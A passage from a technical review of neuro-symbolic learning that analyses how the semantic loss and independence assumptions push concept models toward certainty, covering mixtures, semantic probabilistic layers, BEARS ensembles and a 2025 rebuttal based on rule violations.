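The forced certainty can be correct, since the right answer for a clear image also fixes every concept. The theorem matters when the evidence leaves several permitted vectors open, because the model must then choose among them to reach zero loss. It applies only to systems that impose the factorisation. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that concepts must be independent among the field's misconceptions and calls independence a modelling choice.

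### The shape of the solutions

A factorised distribution over n binary concepts consists of n probabilities, so it is a point in an n-dimensional cube. For the traffic light, the cube is a square with p(r) on the horizontal axis and p(g) on the vertical one. Its four corners are the four concept vectors. The implicant "red off" corresponds to the left edge, where p(r) is 0 and p(g) can be anything. "Green off" corresponds to the bottom edge. The two edges meet at the corner where both lights are off. The semantic loss is zero only on these two edges.

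For any constraint, each implicant corresponds to a face of the cube, counting corners and edges as faces. On that face, the coordinates of the fixed concepts are fixed at 0 or 1, and those of the open concepts can take any value from 0 to 1. Since every implicant extends some prime implicant, its face lies inside that prime implicant's face. The set of zero-loss distributions is therefore the union of the prime implicants' faces.

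Van Krieken and colleagues also prove that this description needs every prime implicant. Their example has three concepts, a, b and c, and four permitted vectors: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Two prime implicants, "b on and c off" and "a on and c on", cover all four vectors. But a model can also assign probability 1 to both a and b being on and probability 1/2 to c being on. This distribution lies only on the face of a third prime implicant, "a on and b on". For some formulas, the number of prime implicants grows at least in proportion to 3ⁿ/n, which eventually exceeds the number of concept vectors, so computing the full shape is practical only for small constraints.

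The table compares the shapes for several constraints.

| Constraint | Permitted vectors | Prime implicants | Zero-loss factorised distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first of two concepts is on | 2 | 1 | One edge |
| Red and green are not both on | 3 | 2 | Two edges that meet at a corner |
| Two binary digits differ (XOR) | 2 | 2 | Two isolated points |
| Two digits from 0 to 9 add up to 9 | 10 | 10 | Ten isolated points |
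| Three lamps are neither all on nor all off | 6 | 6 | A closed ring of six edges |

The constraint on three lamps is a relabelled example from van Krieken and colleagues, who use it to show that the solutions can surround a hole. A factorised model can move around this ring of solutions by changing its estimate for one lamp at a time, but it cannot cross the hole. They suggest using computational homology, which detects such holes algebraically, to judge how complicated a route an optimiser might need. They do not test whether holes slow training.

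### When the solutions are convex

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A function is convex if its value at any point between two others never exceeds the corresponding weighted average of its values at those two points. Convex functions are easy to minimise because any local minimum is also a global minimum.

For a joint model, the semantic loss is convex in the probabilities of the concept vectors, because the probability of the constraint is a sum of some of these probabilities and the negative logarithm of a sum is convex. For a factorised model, van Krieken and colleagues prove that the loss is convex in the n concept probabilities only if the constraint has exactly one prime implicant.

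The traffic light example shows how convexity fails. "Only red on" is the point (1, 0) and "only green on" is the point (0, 1), and both have zero loss. At their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), both lights are on with probability 1/4, so the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose there are two different prime implicants, and for each choose a distribution that fixes exactly the concepts in that implicant. A distribution partway between the two fixes only the concepts that both implicants set to the same value. These are fewer than either implicant contains, because neither can contain the other. A prime implicant that loses any of its values no longer guarantees the constraint, so the intermediate distribution has a positive loss.

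A constraint with a single prime implicant specifies the values of certain concepts and leaves the rest unconstrained. The loss is then the sum of −log p over the specified values, as in ordinary supervised learning. Convexity therefore holds only for constraints that do not require neuro-symbolic methods.

These statements treat the loss as a function of the predicted probabilities. A neural network computes those probabilities from its weights, and the loss is generally not convex in the weights for either kind of model. The theorem therefore does not imply that a network with joint outputs is easier to train.

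### When the solutions are connected

Even if the solutions do not form a convex set, a model might be able to move from one to another without raising its loss. To find out when this is possible, van Krieken and colleagues draw a graph with one node for each permitted vector and a link between any two vectors covered by the same prime implicant. They prove that the set of zero-loss distributions is connected exactly when this graph is connected.

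An equivalent test is whether one can get from any permitted vector to any other by changing one concept at a time, without passing through a forbidden vector. The traffic light passes because one can get from "only red on" to "only green on" by switching red off and then switching green on. XOR fails because getting from (0, 1) to (1, 0) requires changing both digits at once. Digit addition also fails because changing only one digit always changes the sum.

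In the XOR task, one can calculate what it costs to cross from one solution to the other. To get from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the probability p₁ that the first digit is a 1 must fall continuously from 1 to 0, so at some moment it equals 1/2. The label 1 then has probability 1/2, whatever the other digit's probability is, because

½ (1 − p₂) + ½ p₂ = ½.

Every continuous path between the two solutions therefore reaches a loss of at least ln 2 (about 0.69). A joint model can shift its probability gradually from one vector to the other while the loss stays at zero.

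Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that such losses are difficult to optimise. Their geometry makes this plausible, but they did not measure how often networks get stuck in training because the solutions are disconnected. Isolated solutions need not prevent learning: Manhaeve and colleagues' network learned to recognise digits from sums, although the ten solutions for the sum 9 are all isolated from one another. The geometry describes one pair of images at a time, but the same digits also appear in pairs with other sums. With a shared classifier, these other pairs rule out the wrong solutions, although they do not in XOR.

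### Conditioning on the constraint

A common reply to the theorem is to condition a factorised distribution on the constraint, which means removing the forbidden vectors and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. If each light has probability 1/2 of being on, each of the four vectors has probability 1/4. Removing the vector with both lights on and dividing the other probabilities by 3/4 gives each permitted vector probability 1/3. Conditioning has thus turned two independent estimates into a distribution that no factorised model can represent directly.

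Van Krieken and colleagues accept this calculation and state that conditioning can produce every distribution over the three permitted vectors. An even split between "only red" and "only green" is a small exception. It requires "neither on" to have probability 0, so the model must give one light probability 1, and conditioning then leaves only one possible vector. The model can come close, since giving both lights probability 0.99 results in about 0.4975 each for "only red" and "only green" after conditioning. Before conditioning, however, this model gives the forbidden vector a probability of 0.98 and has a loss of about 3.9.

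They answer that the untrained model has the even split, but training on the constraint removes it. The semantic loss depends on the distribution before conditioning, and at (1/2, 1/2) it is 0.29, which is not a minimum. Both derivatives are 1/6 there, so gradient descent lowers the two probabilities together. After 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, each has fallen to about 0.02, and the conditioned distribution gives "neither on" a probability of about 0.95.

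Computing the semantic loss after conditioning would not help either. A conditioned distribution satisfies the constraint by construction, so its loss and gradient are zero for every setting of the model's parameters. The constraint would still rule out forbidden answers, but the network would need another training signal.

A further theorem shows that conditioning a factorised distribution on the constraint produces another factorised distribution exactly when some implicant covers all the permitted vectors that have positive probability under the original. If there is such an implicant, conditioning fixes the values in it and leaves the probabilities of the other concepts unchanged. The printed proof mistakenly rescales these probabilities, but the theorem is correct without the rescaling. Conversely, a conditioned distribution always satisfies the constraint, so if it is factorised, the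 main theorem guarantees that such an implicant exists.

For the traffic light, the condition holds only if the model was already certain about at least one of the lights. If it was uncertain about both, all three permitted vectors have positive probability, and no implicant covers all three.

### Fuzzy logics

Fuzzy systems such as Logic Tensor Networks work with degrees of truth instead of probabilities, and whether they share the bias depends on their formulas for the logical connectives. The traffic-light rule says "red is off or green is off", so its degree of truth depends on the formula for "or". Write r and g for the degrees to which red and green are on. The three common choices are:

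- product logic: 1 − r × g
- Gödel logic: the larger of 1 − r and 1 − g
- Łukasiewicz logic: 2 − r − g, or 1 if that is smaller

Product logic has the same minima as the semantic loss because the two formulas agree. Gödel logic makes the rule fully true under the same condition, that r or g is 0, but its gradient affects only the light with the smaller value. If red starts at 0.8 and green at 0.75, training lowers green to 0 and leaves red at 0.8.

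Łukasiewicz logic does not have this bias. The rule is fully true whenever r + g is at most 1, including at the undecided point where both are 1/2. Van Krieken and colleagues print the condition as r + g ≤ 0.5, but their own formula gives a bound of 1. If training started from 0.8 and 0.75 and adjusted the values directly, it would lower both by 0.275 and stop at 0.525 and 0.475.

However, if one reads the two values as independent probabilities, the lights are still on together with probability 0.25, so the probability of obeying the rule is only 0.75. The loss no longer discourages this, because the fuzzy rule is already completely true.

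Łukasiewicz logic can also fail to provide a gradient when a formula is far from true. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains that the logic's formula for "and" with n parts has a non-zero gradient only if the parts' degrees of truth add up to more than n − 1. Ten statements joined by "and" must therefore be more than 0.9 true on average before training can improve any of them. *Time to Reason* (2026), which applies the three logics to rules about sequences of events, found that product logic gave the most informative gradients. Van Krieken and colleagues had suggested that the absence of a deterministic bias might explain why Łukasiewicz logic often works well in realistic settings. Both observations can hold, since a loss can avoid forcing a choice and still provide little guidance for training, but neither establishes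 which effect matters more in a given task. The general theorem covers only probabilistic losses, and van Krieken and colleagues worked out just this one rule for fuzzy logics.

### Joint models also drift towards the corners

To see which solutions training finds, van Krieken and colleagues simulated the traffic light without images or a neural network. The factorised model had two adjustable scores, one for each light. The joint model had four, one for each concept vector, which a softmax function turned into probabilities. Every run started with a probability of 0.7 that both lights were on. Gradient descent then minimised the semantic loss for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

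The factorised models ended on the two edges that the theorem predicts. The joint models spread over the whole triangle of permitted distributions, but mostly near its corners, where one vector has almost all the probability. Being able to express uncertainty was therefore not enough to preserve it during training.

The softmax function causes this drift. In each step, the score of a permitted vector rises in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose a joint model starts with 0.7 on the forbidden vector and 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 on the permitted ones. At first, the score of the most probable permitted vector rises three times as fast as that of the least probable. After 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the three probabilities are about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the ratio between the top two has grown from 1.5 to more than 20.

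Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) had already proved a general version of this effect in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, for classifiers whose training labels list several acceptable answers. For a model with one linear layer and a softmax output, training on a single example eventually gives all the probability to the acceptable answer that was most probable at the start. If several acceptable answers tie for most probable, they share it equally. Zombori and colleagues observed the same tendency in experiments with larger networks.

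Both kinds of model can thus end up overconfident under the semantic loss, but for different reasons. For the joint model, an even split between the acceptable answers has zero loss, and another loss function can preserve it. Zombori and colleagues' Libra-loss does this in the one-layer model by raising the probabilities of the acceptable answers together and keeping their ratios unchanged. A factorised model that is uncertain about both lights has a positive semantic loss, regardless of the loss function used in training.

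The simulation rewards a model only for satisfying the rule and never presents a case that breaks it. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) object mainly to this lack of negative examples.

### Adding a reward for uncertainty

If training destroys uncertainty, an obvious remedy is to reward the model for keeping it. Van Krieken and colleagues repeated the simulation with the loss

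(1 − α) L − α H,

where L is the semantic loss, H is a term that is highest when the three permitted vectors are equally probable, and the weight α sets the balance between them. They call H an entropy. The formula they print is the average of the three probabilities, which cannot be what they used. For a factorised model, that average equals (1 − p(r) p(g))/3, so it is highest on the same two edges as before and does not reward uncertainty at all. The average of the logarithms of the three probabilities does reward it, and it reproduces the result they report.

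With α = 0.1, every factorised model ended at the same point, with a probability of 0.023 that both lights are on. Under the logarithmic version of H, this point is p(r) = p(g) ≈ 0.152, which gives "only red" and "only green" probabilities of about 0.13 each and "neither on" 0.72. The model does not fully comply with the rule and is still far from an even split. Smaller weights brought it closer to compliance but also closer to certainty that both lights are off. The reward favours a distribution that a factorised model cannot represent, so any setting of α is a compromise between breaking the rule and ruling out permitted cases.

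The joint model has no such conflict, because an even split satisfies the rule completely. With α = 0.1, all the joint models ended close to an even split. With α = 0.01, they were spread almost evenly over the triangle, and each stayed near its starting distribution conditioned on the rule. This roughly preserves the relative probabilities each model started with among the options the rule allows, which is arguably the best outcome when the rule is the only new information. But the result is fragile, because an even split is the exact optimum for every positive α, so a model that still favours some options has not finished training. Van Krieken and colleagues expect that finding a suitable weight would be extremely difficult in practice.

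## Mixtures and ensembles of factorised models (2022 to 2024)

A factorised model that divides its probability between "only red on" and "only green on" must also give some probability to both lights being on. A table with a separate probability for every concept vector avoids this, but it becomes too large after a few dozen concepts. Averaging several factorised models is a compromise. Each model is still a product of concept probabilities, but their average usually is not, so it can represent dependencies between concepts.

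### How averaging creates dependence

Suppose there are M factorised models, with weights λ₁ to λ_M that add up to 1. Their average, also called a mixture, is

p(c | x) = Σ λₘ pₘ(c | x), summed over all members m.

In the XOR task with label 1, suppose one member assigns probability 1 to (0, 1) and another assigns probability 1 to (1, 0). An equally weighted mixture of the two gives each of these vectors probability 1/2 and gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) probability 0. Each digit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the correct label still has probability 1, so the semantic loss is zero.

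The calculation has to average the probabilities of whole concept vectors, because averaging the digit probabilities first and then multiplying them would produce another factorised model, with a loss of 0.69.

Members that disagree about only one concept create no dependence. For two members with weights λ and 1 − λ, the covariance between two binary concepts is

λ(1 − λ)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂),

where aₘ and bₘ are the probabilities that member m gives to the two concepts. It is zero unless the members disagree about both. In the XOR example it is −1/4, which exactly cancels the probability of 1/4 that independent digits would give to (1, 1).

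### Semantic probabilistic layers

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, used mixtures as one way to build a more expressive output layer. They worked on tasks in which the training data contain the correct value of every output and a known constraint defines the legal combinations. Their layer computes

p(c | x) = q(c | x) k(c) / Z(x),

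where q is a flexible distribution over concept vectors and k(c) is 1 if the constraint permits c and 0 if it does not. Z(x) is the sum of q(c | x) k(c) over all vectors, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The layer can therefore never output a forbidden vector, even on unfamiliar inputs.

This is conditioning on the constraint, which gives no training signal when the constraint is the only supervision. Here the signal comes from the annotated outputs, because training raises the probability of the correct vector relative to the other permitted vectors.

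The difficult part is computing Z(x). If q is a single factorised model, Z(x) is the weighted model count, which takes one pass through the compiled constraint circuit. If q is a mixture of M factorised models, Z(x) is the weighted average of their counts, so computing it takes M passes. Ahmed and colleagues use a more general result, in which q is itself a circuit of weighted sums and products. If this circuit and the constraint circuit split the variables in compatible ways, computing Z(x) takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. A mixture of factorised models is compatible with every constraint circuit of the required kind.

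A second version of the layer uses only the constraint circuit and attaches learned weights to its OR gates. This turns the list of legal combinations into a distribution over them. The number of weights depends on the constraint, although extra sum gates can increase it.

The table shows the percentage of test cases in which each method got the whole output right and, in brackets, the percentage in which the output was legal.

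| Task | Independent outputs | Independent outputs with semantic loss | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path in a 4-by-4 grid | 5.6 (7.0) | 28.5 (75.2) | 37.6 (100) |
| A person's ranking of four types of sushi | 1.0 (2.7) | 15.0 (69.8) | 20.8 (100) |
| Cheapest route across a map from the game Warcraft II | 55.0 (56.9) | 59.4 (61.2) | 78.2 (100) |

On the Warcraft maps, the factorised baselines got slightly more squares right than the semantic probabilistic layer, 97.7 per cent against 96.3. They predict each square separately, so they can get nearly all of them right and still leave a gap in the route. When the semantic probabilistic layer predicted the wrong route, that route was still connected, and its path cost was almost the same as the correct route's.

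The new layer both enforces the constraint and represents dependence, so these comparisons cannot separate the two effects. Another experiment separates them better. It used 12 tasks in which the outputs form a hierarchy of classes, and the competing network also obeyed the constraint every time. The semantic probabilistic layer got the whole output right significantly more often on 11 of them. When classifying microalgae, for example, it did so in 58.7 per cent of cases, against 48.2 per cent for the competing network. Obeying the constraint cannot explain that gain, but representing dependence may not be the only cause, because the two networks also differ in other ways. None of the experiments concerns reasoning shortcuts, since the annotations already determine what each output means.

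### How many members a mixture needs

van Krieken and colleagues worked out in 2024 what mixtures can represent when they satisfy a constraint with certainty. The probability of satisfying it is the weighted average of the members' probabilities, so it equals 1 only if every member with positive weight satisfies the constraint on its own. By the implicant theorem, each of these members must fix the values of some implicant, but different members can fix different ones.

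Two members are enough to connect all the zero-loss solutions. In the XOR task, a single factorised model cannot move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) without reaching a loss of at least 0.69. A mixture can start with all its weight on a member that is certain of (1, 0). The other member has weight 0, so it can move to (0, 1) without affecting the output. The weight can then shift gradually from one member to the other while the loss stays at zero. However, training may not follow this path, because a member's gradient is proportional to its weight. A member with weight 0 gets no gradient, and at zero loss no member gets any.

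Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the minimum number of members needed to give every permitted vector some probability is the size of the smallest set of prime implicants that covers them all. Fewer members would leave out a permitted vector, because all the vectors to which a member gives probability must be covered by a single prime implicant. One member for each prime implicant in the smallest set is enough if each member gives some probability to both values of every concept its implicant doesn't fix.

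The traffic light needs two members. One fixes red as off and gives green a probability of 2/3, while the other fixes green as off and gives red a probability of 2/3. With equal weights, the mixture gives "only red on" and "only green on" a probability of 1/3 each. "Neither on" also has a probability of 1/3, with 1/6 coming from each member. Two members can represent every distribution over the three permitted vectors if the weights and the probabilities that are not fixed are allowed to vary.

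Covering every pair of digits that sums to 3 takes four members, one for each of (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Changing only one digit always changes the sum, so a member that satisfies the constraint must be certain of a single pair. With only three members, at least one pair would have probability 0.

The number of solutions grows exponentially when the digits form longer numbers. With leading zeros allowed, there are 10 ways for two one-digit numbers to add up to 9, 100 ways for two two-digit numbers to add up to 99, and 1,000 ways for two three-digit numbers to add up to 999. Changing one digit still changes the sum, so every solution needs its own member. The mixture then has about n times as many parameters as a direct list of the solutions' probabilities. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that mixtures do not use parameters efficiently in general.

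Giving every permitted vector some probability is also easier than representing every distribution over those vectors. The rule "at least one of 20 lamps is on" has 20 prime implicants, one for each lamp, and 20 members can cover all its permitted vectors. But there are 1,048,575 such vectors, and each member adds only 21 adjustable numbers (20 probabilities and a weight), so a mixture needs at least 49,933 members to represent every distribution over them.

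Nested mixtures can avoid some of this growth. Suppose there are ten pairs of lamps, and exactly one lamp in each pair is on. A flat mixture needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members to cover all the combinations. A circuit that mixes two alternatives within each pair and multiplies the ten results covers the same combinations with 20 small components. This works because the constraint applies to each pair separately, whereas carrying links the digits of a sum.

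A model also may not need to cover every permitted vector. In XOR with four digits, eight vectors yield the label 1, so covering them takes eight members. But with one shared digit classifier, the only permitted groundings are the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1, so two members can represent an even split between them.

### Training an ensemble to disagree

The semantic loss does not encourage the members of a mixture to differ, since it is zero whichever admissible groundings they learn. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) adds a term that rewards disagreement between members.

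BEARS aims for shortcut awareness rather than prevention. The model should be confident about the concepts that the labels determine and uncertain about the others, without requiring concept annotations.

In the example of the car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights, one member of the ensemble might classify both as red lights and another might classify both as pedestrians. With either member, the car always stops when it should. Their average gives "pedestrian" and "red light" probability 1/2 each whenever either is present, but its predictions for green lights are still certain. The ensemble's concept predictions are no more accurate than a single member's, but a user can see which concepts to distrust.

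Marconato and colleagues formalise the aim as an optimisation problem. Among all models that predict the labels perfectly, they look for the one whose predicted concepts have the highest entropy given the true concepts. The true concepts are unavailable in training, but the entropy of an ensemble's output can be computed from the images. It has two parts:

entropy of the average = average over members of (divergence from the ensemble average + the member's own entropy).

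The Kullback–Leibler divergence used here is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A factorised model that solves XOR must be certain about both digits, so its entropy is zero. All the ensemble's uncertainty must therefore come from disagreement between its members.

BEARS trains the members one after another. The first learns in the usual way, and member t then maximises

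log pₜ(y | x) + γ₁ KL(pₜ ‖ p̄ₜ) + γ₂ H(pₜ).

The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards distance from the ensemble, and the third rewards the member's own uncertainty. The distribution p̄ₜ is the equally weighted average of the first t members, including the new one. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight the second and third terms.

Suppose the first XOR member has learned the correct grounding. A second member has a divergence of 0 if it copies the first and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it swaps 0 and 1. Both options fit the labels equally well, so the objective favours the swap. A third member then has a divergence of about 0.41 with either grounding. If the third copies the first, a fourth has a divergence of 0.29 if it does the same and 0.69 if it swaps. The objective therefore pushes the ensemble towards an even division between the two groundings. Including the new member in the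 average limits the t-th member's divergence to ln t. Otherwise, the divergence could become infinite and outweigh the fit to the labels.

The method depends on the choice of γ₁ and γ₂. Marconato and colleagues found that small values let the members converge on the same shortcut, while large values produced varied members that fitted the labels poorly. They therefore searched for values that gave both a low label loss and high diversity.

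The third term had a negligible effect on digit addition, but it helped on a driving task. The implicant theorem may explain this difference. A member must be certain of both digits to predict a sum correctly, but if it is certain there is a pedestrian, it can remain uncertain whether the light is red, because the car must stop anyway.

### The digit and driving tasks

MNIST-Half, which Takemura and colleagues later analysed, uses the digits 0 to 4. Its four training sums allow three ways of reading the digits 2, 3 and 4. MNIST-Even-Odd uses the 16 pairs of even or odd digits from the 2023 experiments. In the Kandinsky task, each example has three images, each with three coloured shapes, and the model predicts whether the third image follows the same pattern as the first two. The rules still hold if the model permutes the colours or exchanges colours with shapes, so many shortcuts are possible.

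The driving task, BDD-OIA, is the closest to a real application. It consists of dashcam frames labelled with whether it is safe to move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Rules connect these actions to 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "the road is clear" or "there is an obstacle on the left". The training set has about 16,000 frames. The neuro-symbolic network learns the concepts from features that a pretrained object detector extracts from each frame. Marconato and colleagues' count of the admissible groundings for this task works out at about 10⁹⁰³, so no ensemble could contain them all.

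### Concept calibration before and after

The concept calibration error measures how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so 0 is ideal. The table gives the errors on MNIST-Half for the three systems that Marconato and colleagues tested. An ordinary deep ensemble also averages several networks, but it doesn't use the rules to make them differ.

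| System | Alone, training sums | Deep ensemble, training sums | BEARS, training sums | Alone, new sums | BEARS, new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

The deep ensembles can represent the same distributions as BEARS with the same number of members, yet they barely improved on a single model. As in the traffic-light simulation, being able to express uncertainty was not enough. Methods that vary one trained network also did worse than BEARS. The best of them, the Laplace approximation, uses small changes to the network's weights and reached 0.55 at best on the training sums. Different groundings probably require very different weights, so small changes are unlikely to find them.

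The absolute values should be treated with some caution. Marconato and colleagues report that the systems without BEARS got about 43 per cent of the concepts right. An always-certain classifier with that accuracy would have an error of 0.57, below the reported values of about 0.70. The comparison between methods is more reliable, since the same measure was applied to all of them.

A low calibration error alone would not show that the model distinguishes affected concepts from unaffected ones, because a model could reduce the error by being uncertain about everything. On MNIST-Half, BEARS remained confident about the value 0 and was uncertain about the others. The uncertainty about the value 1 makes sense because the measure covers predictions of that value for all images, and one of the shortcuts classifies a 3 as a 1. The training sums only determine how the classifier must classify an image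 of a 1.

On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog alone reached an F1 score of 72 out of 100 for actions but only 34 for concepts. BEARS lowered the average calibration error across the concepts from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still poor. The error fell from 0.75 to 0.14 for the concepts related to moving forward and stopping, from 0.79 to 0.10 for those related to turning right, and from 0.59 to 0.02 for those related to turning left. These three groups contain all 21 concepts, so an average of 0.58 is surprisingly high. If the group figures pool several concepts, overconfidence in one may cancel underconfidence in another. The average is therefore the safer guide to how far a user can trust an individual concept.

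Marconato and colleagues report that BEARS preserved the accuracy of label predictions but slightly worsened their calibration in some cases. With DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, the calibration error for labels rose from 0.02 to 0.09 on the training sums, although it fell from 0.92 to 0.39 on new sums.

### Choosing which concepts to label

Since concept annotations are expensive, an annotator should start with the examples the model would learn most from. Marconato and colleagues tested whether they could use the ensemble's uncertainty to find these examples in the Kandinsky task. They first trained DeepProbLog with annotations for ten red squares, because it could not learn to predict the labels without any annotations. At each later step, they revealed the shape and colour of the ten objects with the highest concept entropy and continued training.

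When BEARS's uncertainty was used to choose which objects to annotate, concept accuracy exceeded 90 per cent after 50 annotations. With DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, it levelled off at around 75 per cent, no better than with objects chosen at random. A model that puts almost all its probability on a wrong grounding has low entropy on its mistakes, so ranking objects by entropy does little to show which ones need annotating. The difference between the two methods is the most direct evidence among the results that the ensemble's uncertainty is informative.

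The improvement requires extra computation, which grows with the number of members. Marconato and colleagues used five members for the digit and Kandinsky tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA. On MNIST-Half, training a single DeepProbLog model took 0.011 seconds per batch, while training the fifth member of the ensemble took 0.073 seconds. If every member took as long as the fifth, training all five would take about 33 times as long as training a single model, but the earlier members should be faster because they have fewer predecessors to compare with.

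### Doubt about one input and doubt about a whole grounding

Two models can give the same probabilities for each individual input and still differ in what they are uncertain about. Suppose an XOR ensemble has one member that reads all digits correctly and one that always swaps 0 and 1. For a pair of images showing (0, 1), the ensemble assigns probability 1/2 to each of (0, 1) and (1, 0). A joint model that processes one pair at a time can output the same distribution.

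Now suppose there are two such pairs. Each ensemble member reads both pairs the same way, so the ensemble reads both correctly with probability 1/2 and both incorrectly with probability 1/2. The joint model has a separate distribution for each pair, and these distributions do not represent the fact that the same swap applies to both. Sampling a reading for each pair separately therefore gives contradictory readings half the time.

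For two inputs x and x′, the ensemble defines the distribution

Σ λₘ pₘ(c | x) pₘ(c′ | x′), summed over all members m,

while sampling separately from the joint model corresponds to p(c | x) p(c′ | x′). The joint model has removed the independence assumption between the concepts of one input, but this way of using it assumes independence between inputs.

The output for each input also does not determine which groundings the uncertainty is spread across. For example, two-digit XOR without a shared classifier has 16 admissible groundings. Weighting all 16 equally gives the same probabilities for every pair as splitting the weight equally between the correct grounding and the swap.

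The difference matters when someone annotates an image. If an annotator confirms that one image shows a 0, Bayes' rule reduces the weight of the swapping member to zero, which also determines how the mixture reads every other image. A joint model has no such weight to update, so it needs further training, and the effect on other images depends on how its network generalises. BEARS does not use this advantage of mixtures, since its members keep equal weights and are retrained in its annotation experiment.

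Not every mixture has this advantage. In a semantic probabilistic layer, the network can output different weights and probabilities for each input, so the same component may represent the correct grounding for one image and the swap for another. The diffusion models of concepts proposed in 2025 also define a joint distribution for each input.

Each member of an ensemble must also apply its grounding consistently. With a shared digit classifier, the labels can enforce this. A member that classified dark digits correctly but swapped light ones would give the wrong label to every pair with one dark and one light digit. If the training data contained no such pairs, a single member could mix the two groundings without increasing its training loss.

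Reweighting the members can recover the correct grounding only if one of them has learned it. In the driving example, one member classifies pedestrians as red lights and the other classifies red lights as pedestrians. An annotated pedestrian rules out the first member and an annotated red light rules out the second, so the developers would have to train a new one.

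## The objection that independence is not the cause (April 2025)

The case for mixtures rests partly on the claim that independence causes the deterministic bias. In April 2025, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires disputed this, arguing that the bias appears because van Krieken and colleagues considered only examples that obey the rule. When they added examples that break it, a factorised model learned to recognise both lights of the traffic light.

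### A loss that includes violations

In the 2024 simulation, every example obeys the traffic-light rule, so the loss is −log(1 − p(r) p(g)), where p(r) and p(g) are the probabilities that the red and green lights are on. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires turn the rule into a classification task. Each example has the label 1 if the lights obey the rule and 0 if both are on. For an example with the label 0, the loss is

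−log(p(r) p(g)),

which is low only if the model gives both lights a high probability of being on.

They call the loss without this second case "truncated" and say that the original semantic loss covers both cases. That claim is only partly right, because Xu and colleagues define the semantic loss for a single constraint, with no term for violations. But if we give examples labelled 0 a different constraint, "both lights are on", their definition gives the loss above. In 2024, van Krieken and colleagues also let the constraint change with the label, as it does in digit addition, although their traffic-light simulation used only one constraint.

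Both sides therefore minimise the same quantity for an example that obeys the rule, and the theorem about implicants applies in both cases. They disagree about what a network learns from many examples together.

### A traffic light made of digits

In the experiment, each light was an MNIST image of a digit, 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The training set had 3,200 examples and the test set had 200, 50 for each of the four combinations. Only one combination breaks the rule, so Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires oversampled it to balance the labels. They trained each model 20 times and averaged the results.

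The factorised model had two networks, one for each light, and each received only the image of its own light. The model learned to give a high probability to the correct concept vector for all four combinations, although the labels only indicated whether the rule held.

The joint model was a single network that took both images as input and used a softmax to assign probabilities to the four concept vectors. It recognised violations, but it favoured the same permitted vector for all other inputs. It could therefore predict the label without distinguishing the permitted cases.

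Finally, they retrained the factorised model without violations. It now predicted that both lights were off for every input, even two images of a 1. They concluded that the missing violations cause the bias, and that independence helps because it avoids the joint model's failure.

### What the network learns from a violation

The gradients explain why violations make such a difference. Suppose an untrained factorised model gives every light a probability of 1/2. A permitted pair then lowers the score of each light by 1/6 of the learning rate, whatever the images show. If all the training pairs obey the rule, no pair raises a score, so the model learns to predict "off" for everything.

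Marra and colleagues describe a similar collapse in arithmetic. Suppose a network is given three images of digits, and the only supervision is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this constraint by classifying every image as a 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

A violation raises the score of each light by 1 − p times the learning rate, where p is that light's current probability. At the start, this increase is ½ of the learning rate, and a permitted pair lowers each score by ⅙ of the learning rate. If the four combinations are equally common, an image of a 1 appears in a violation half the time and in a permitted pair half the time, so its score rises on average by ½ × ½ − ½ × ⅙ = ⅙ of the learning rate. An image of a 0 appears only in permitted pairs, so its score falls by ⅙ of the learning rate. The network therefore starts to separate the two digits from the first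 step.

The separation then reinforces itself. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 that a 1 is on and 0.1 that a 0 is on. Training on a permitted pair with one of each lowers the score of the 0 nine times as much as that of the 1, so most of the correction goes to the image that should be off.

### Why a softmax favours one answer

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires attribute the joint model's failure to the winner-take-all effect, which Zombori and colleagues proved for training labels that list several acceptable outputs. The semantic loss fits this setting because each output is a concept vector, and the acceptable ones are those that give the right label.

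A softmax computes the probability of output j from its score zⱼ as

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ), summed over all outputs k.

Let P be the total probability of the acceptable outputs, so that the loss is −log P. If the scores can change freely, a step of gradient descent with learning rate λ changes them as follows:

- the score of an acceptable output rises by λ pⱼ (1 − P) / P
- the score of an unacceptable output falls by λ pⱼ

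An acceptable output therefore gains in proportion to the probability it already has. The ratio pₘ/pₙ of two acceptable outputs depends only on the difference between their scores, so each step multiplies it by

exp(λ (pₘ − pₙ) (1 − P) / P).

This factor is greater than 1 whenever output m is more probable than output n.

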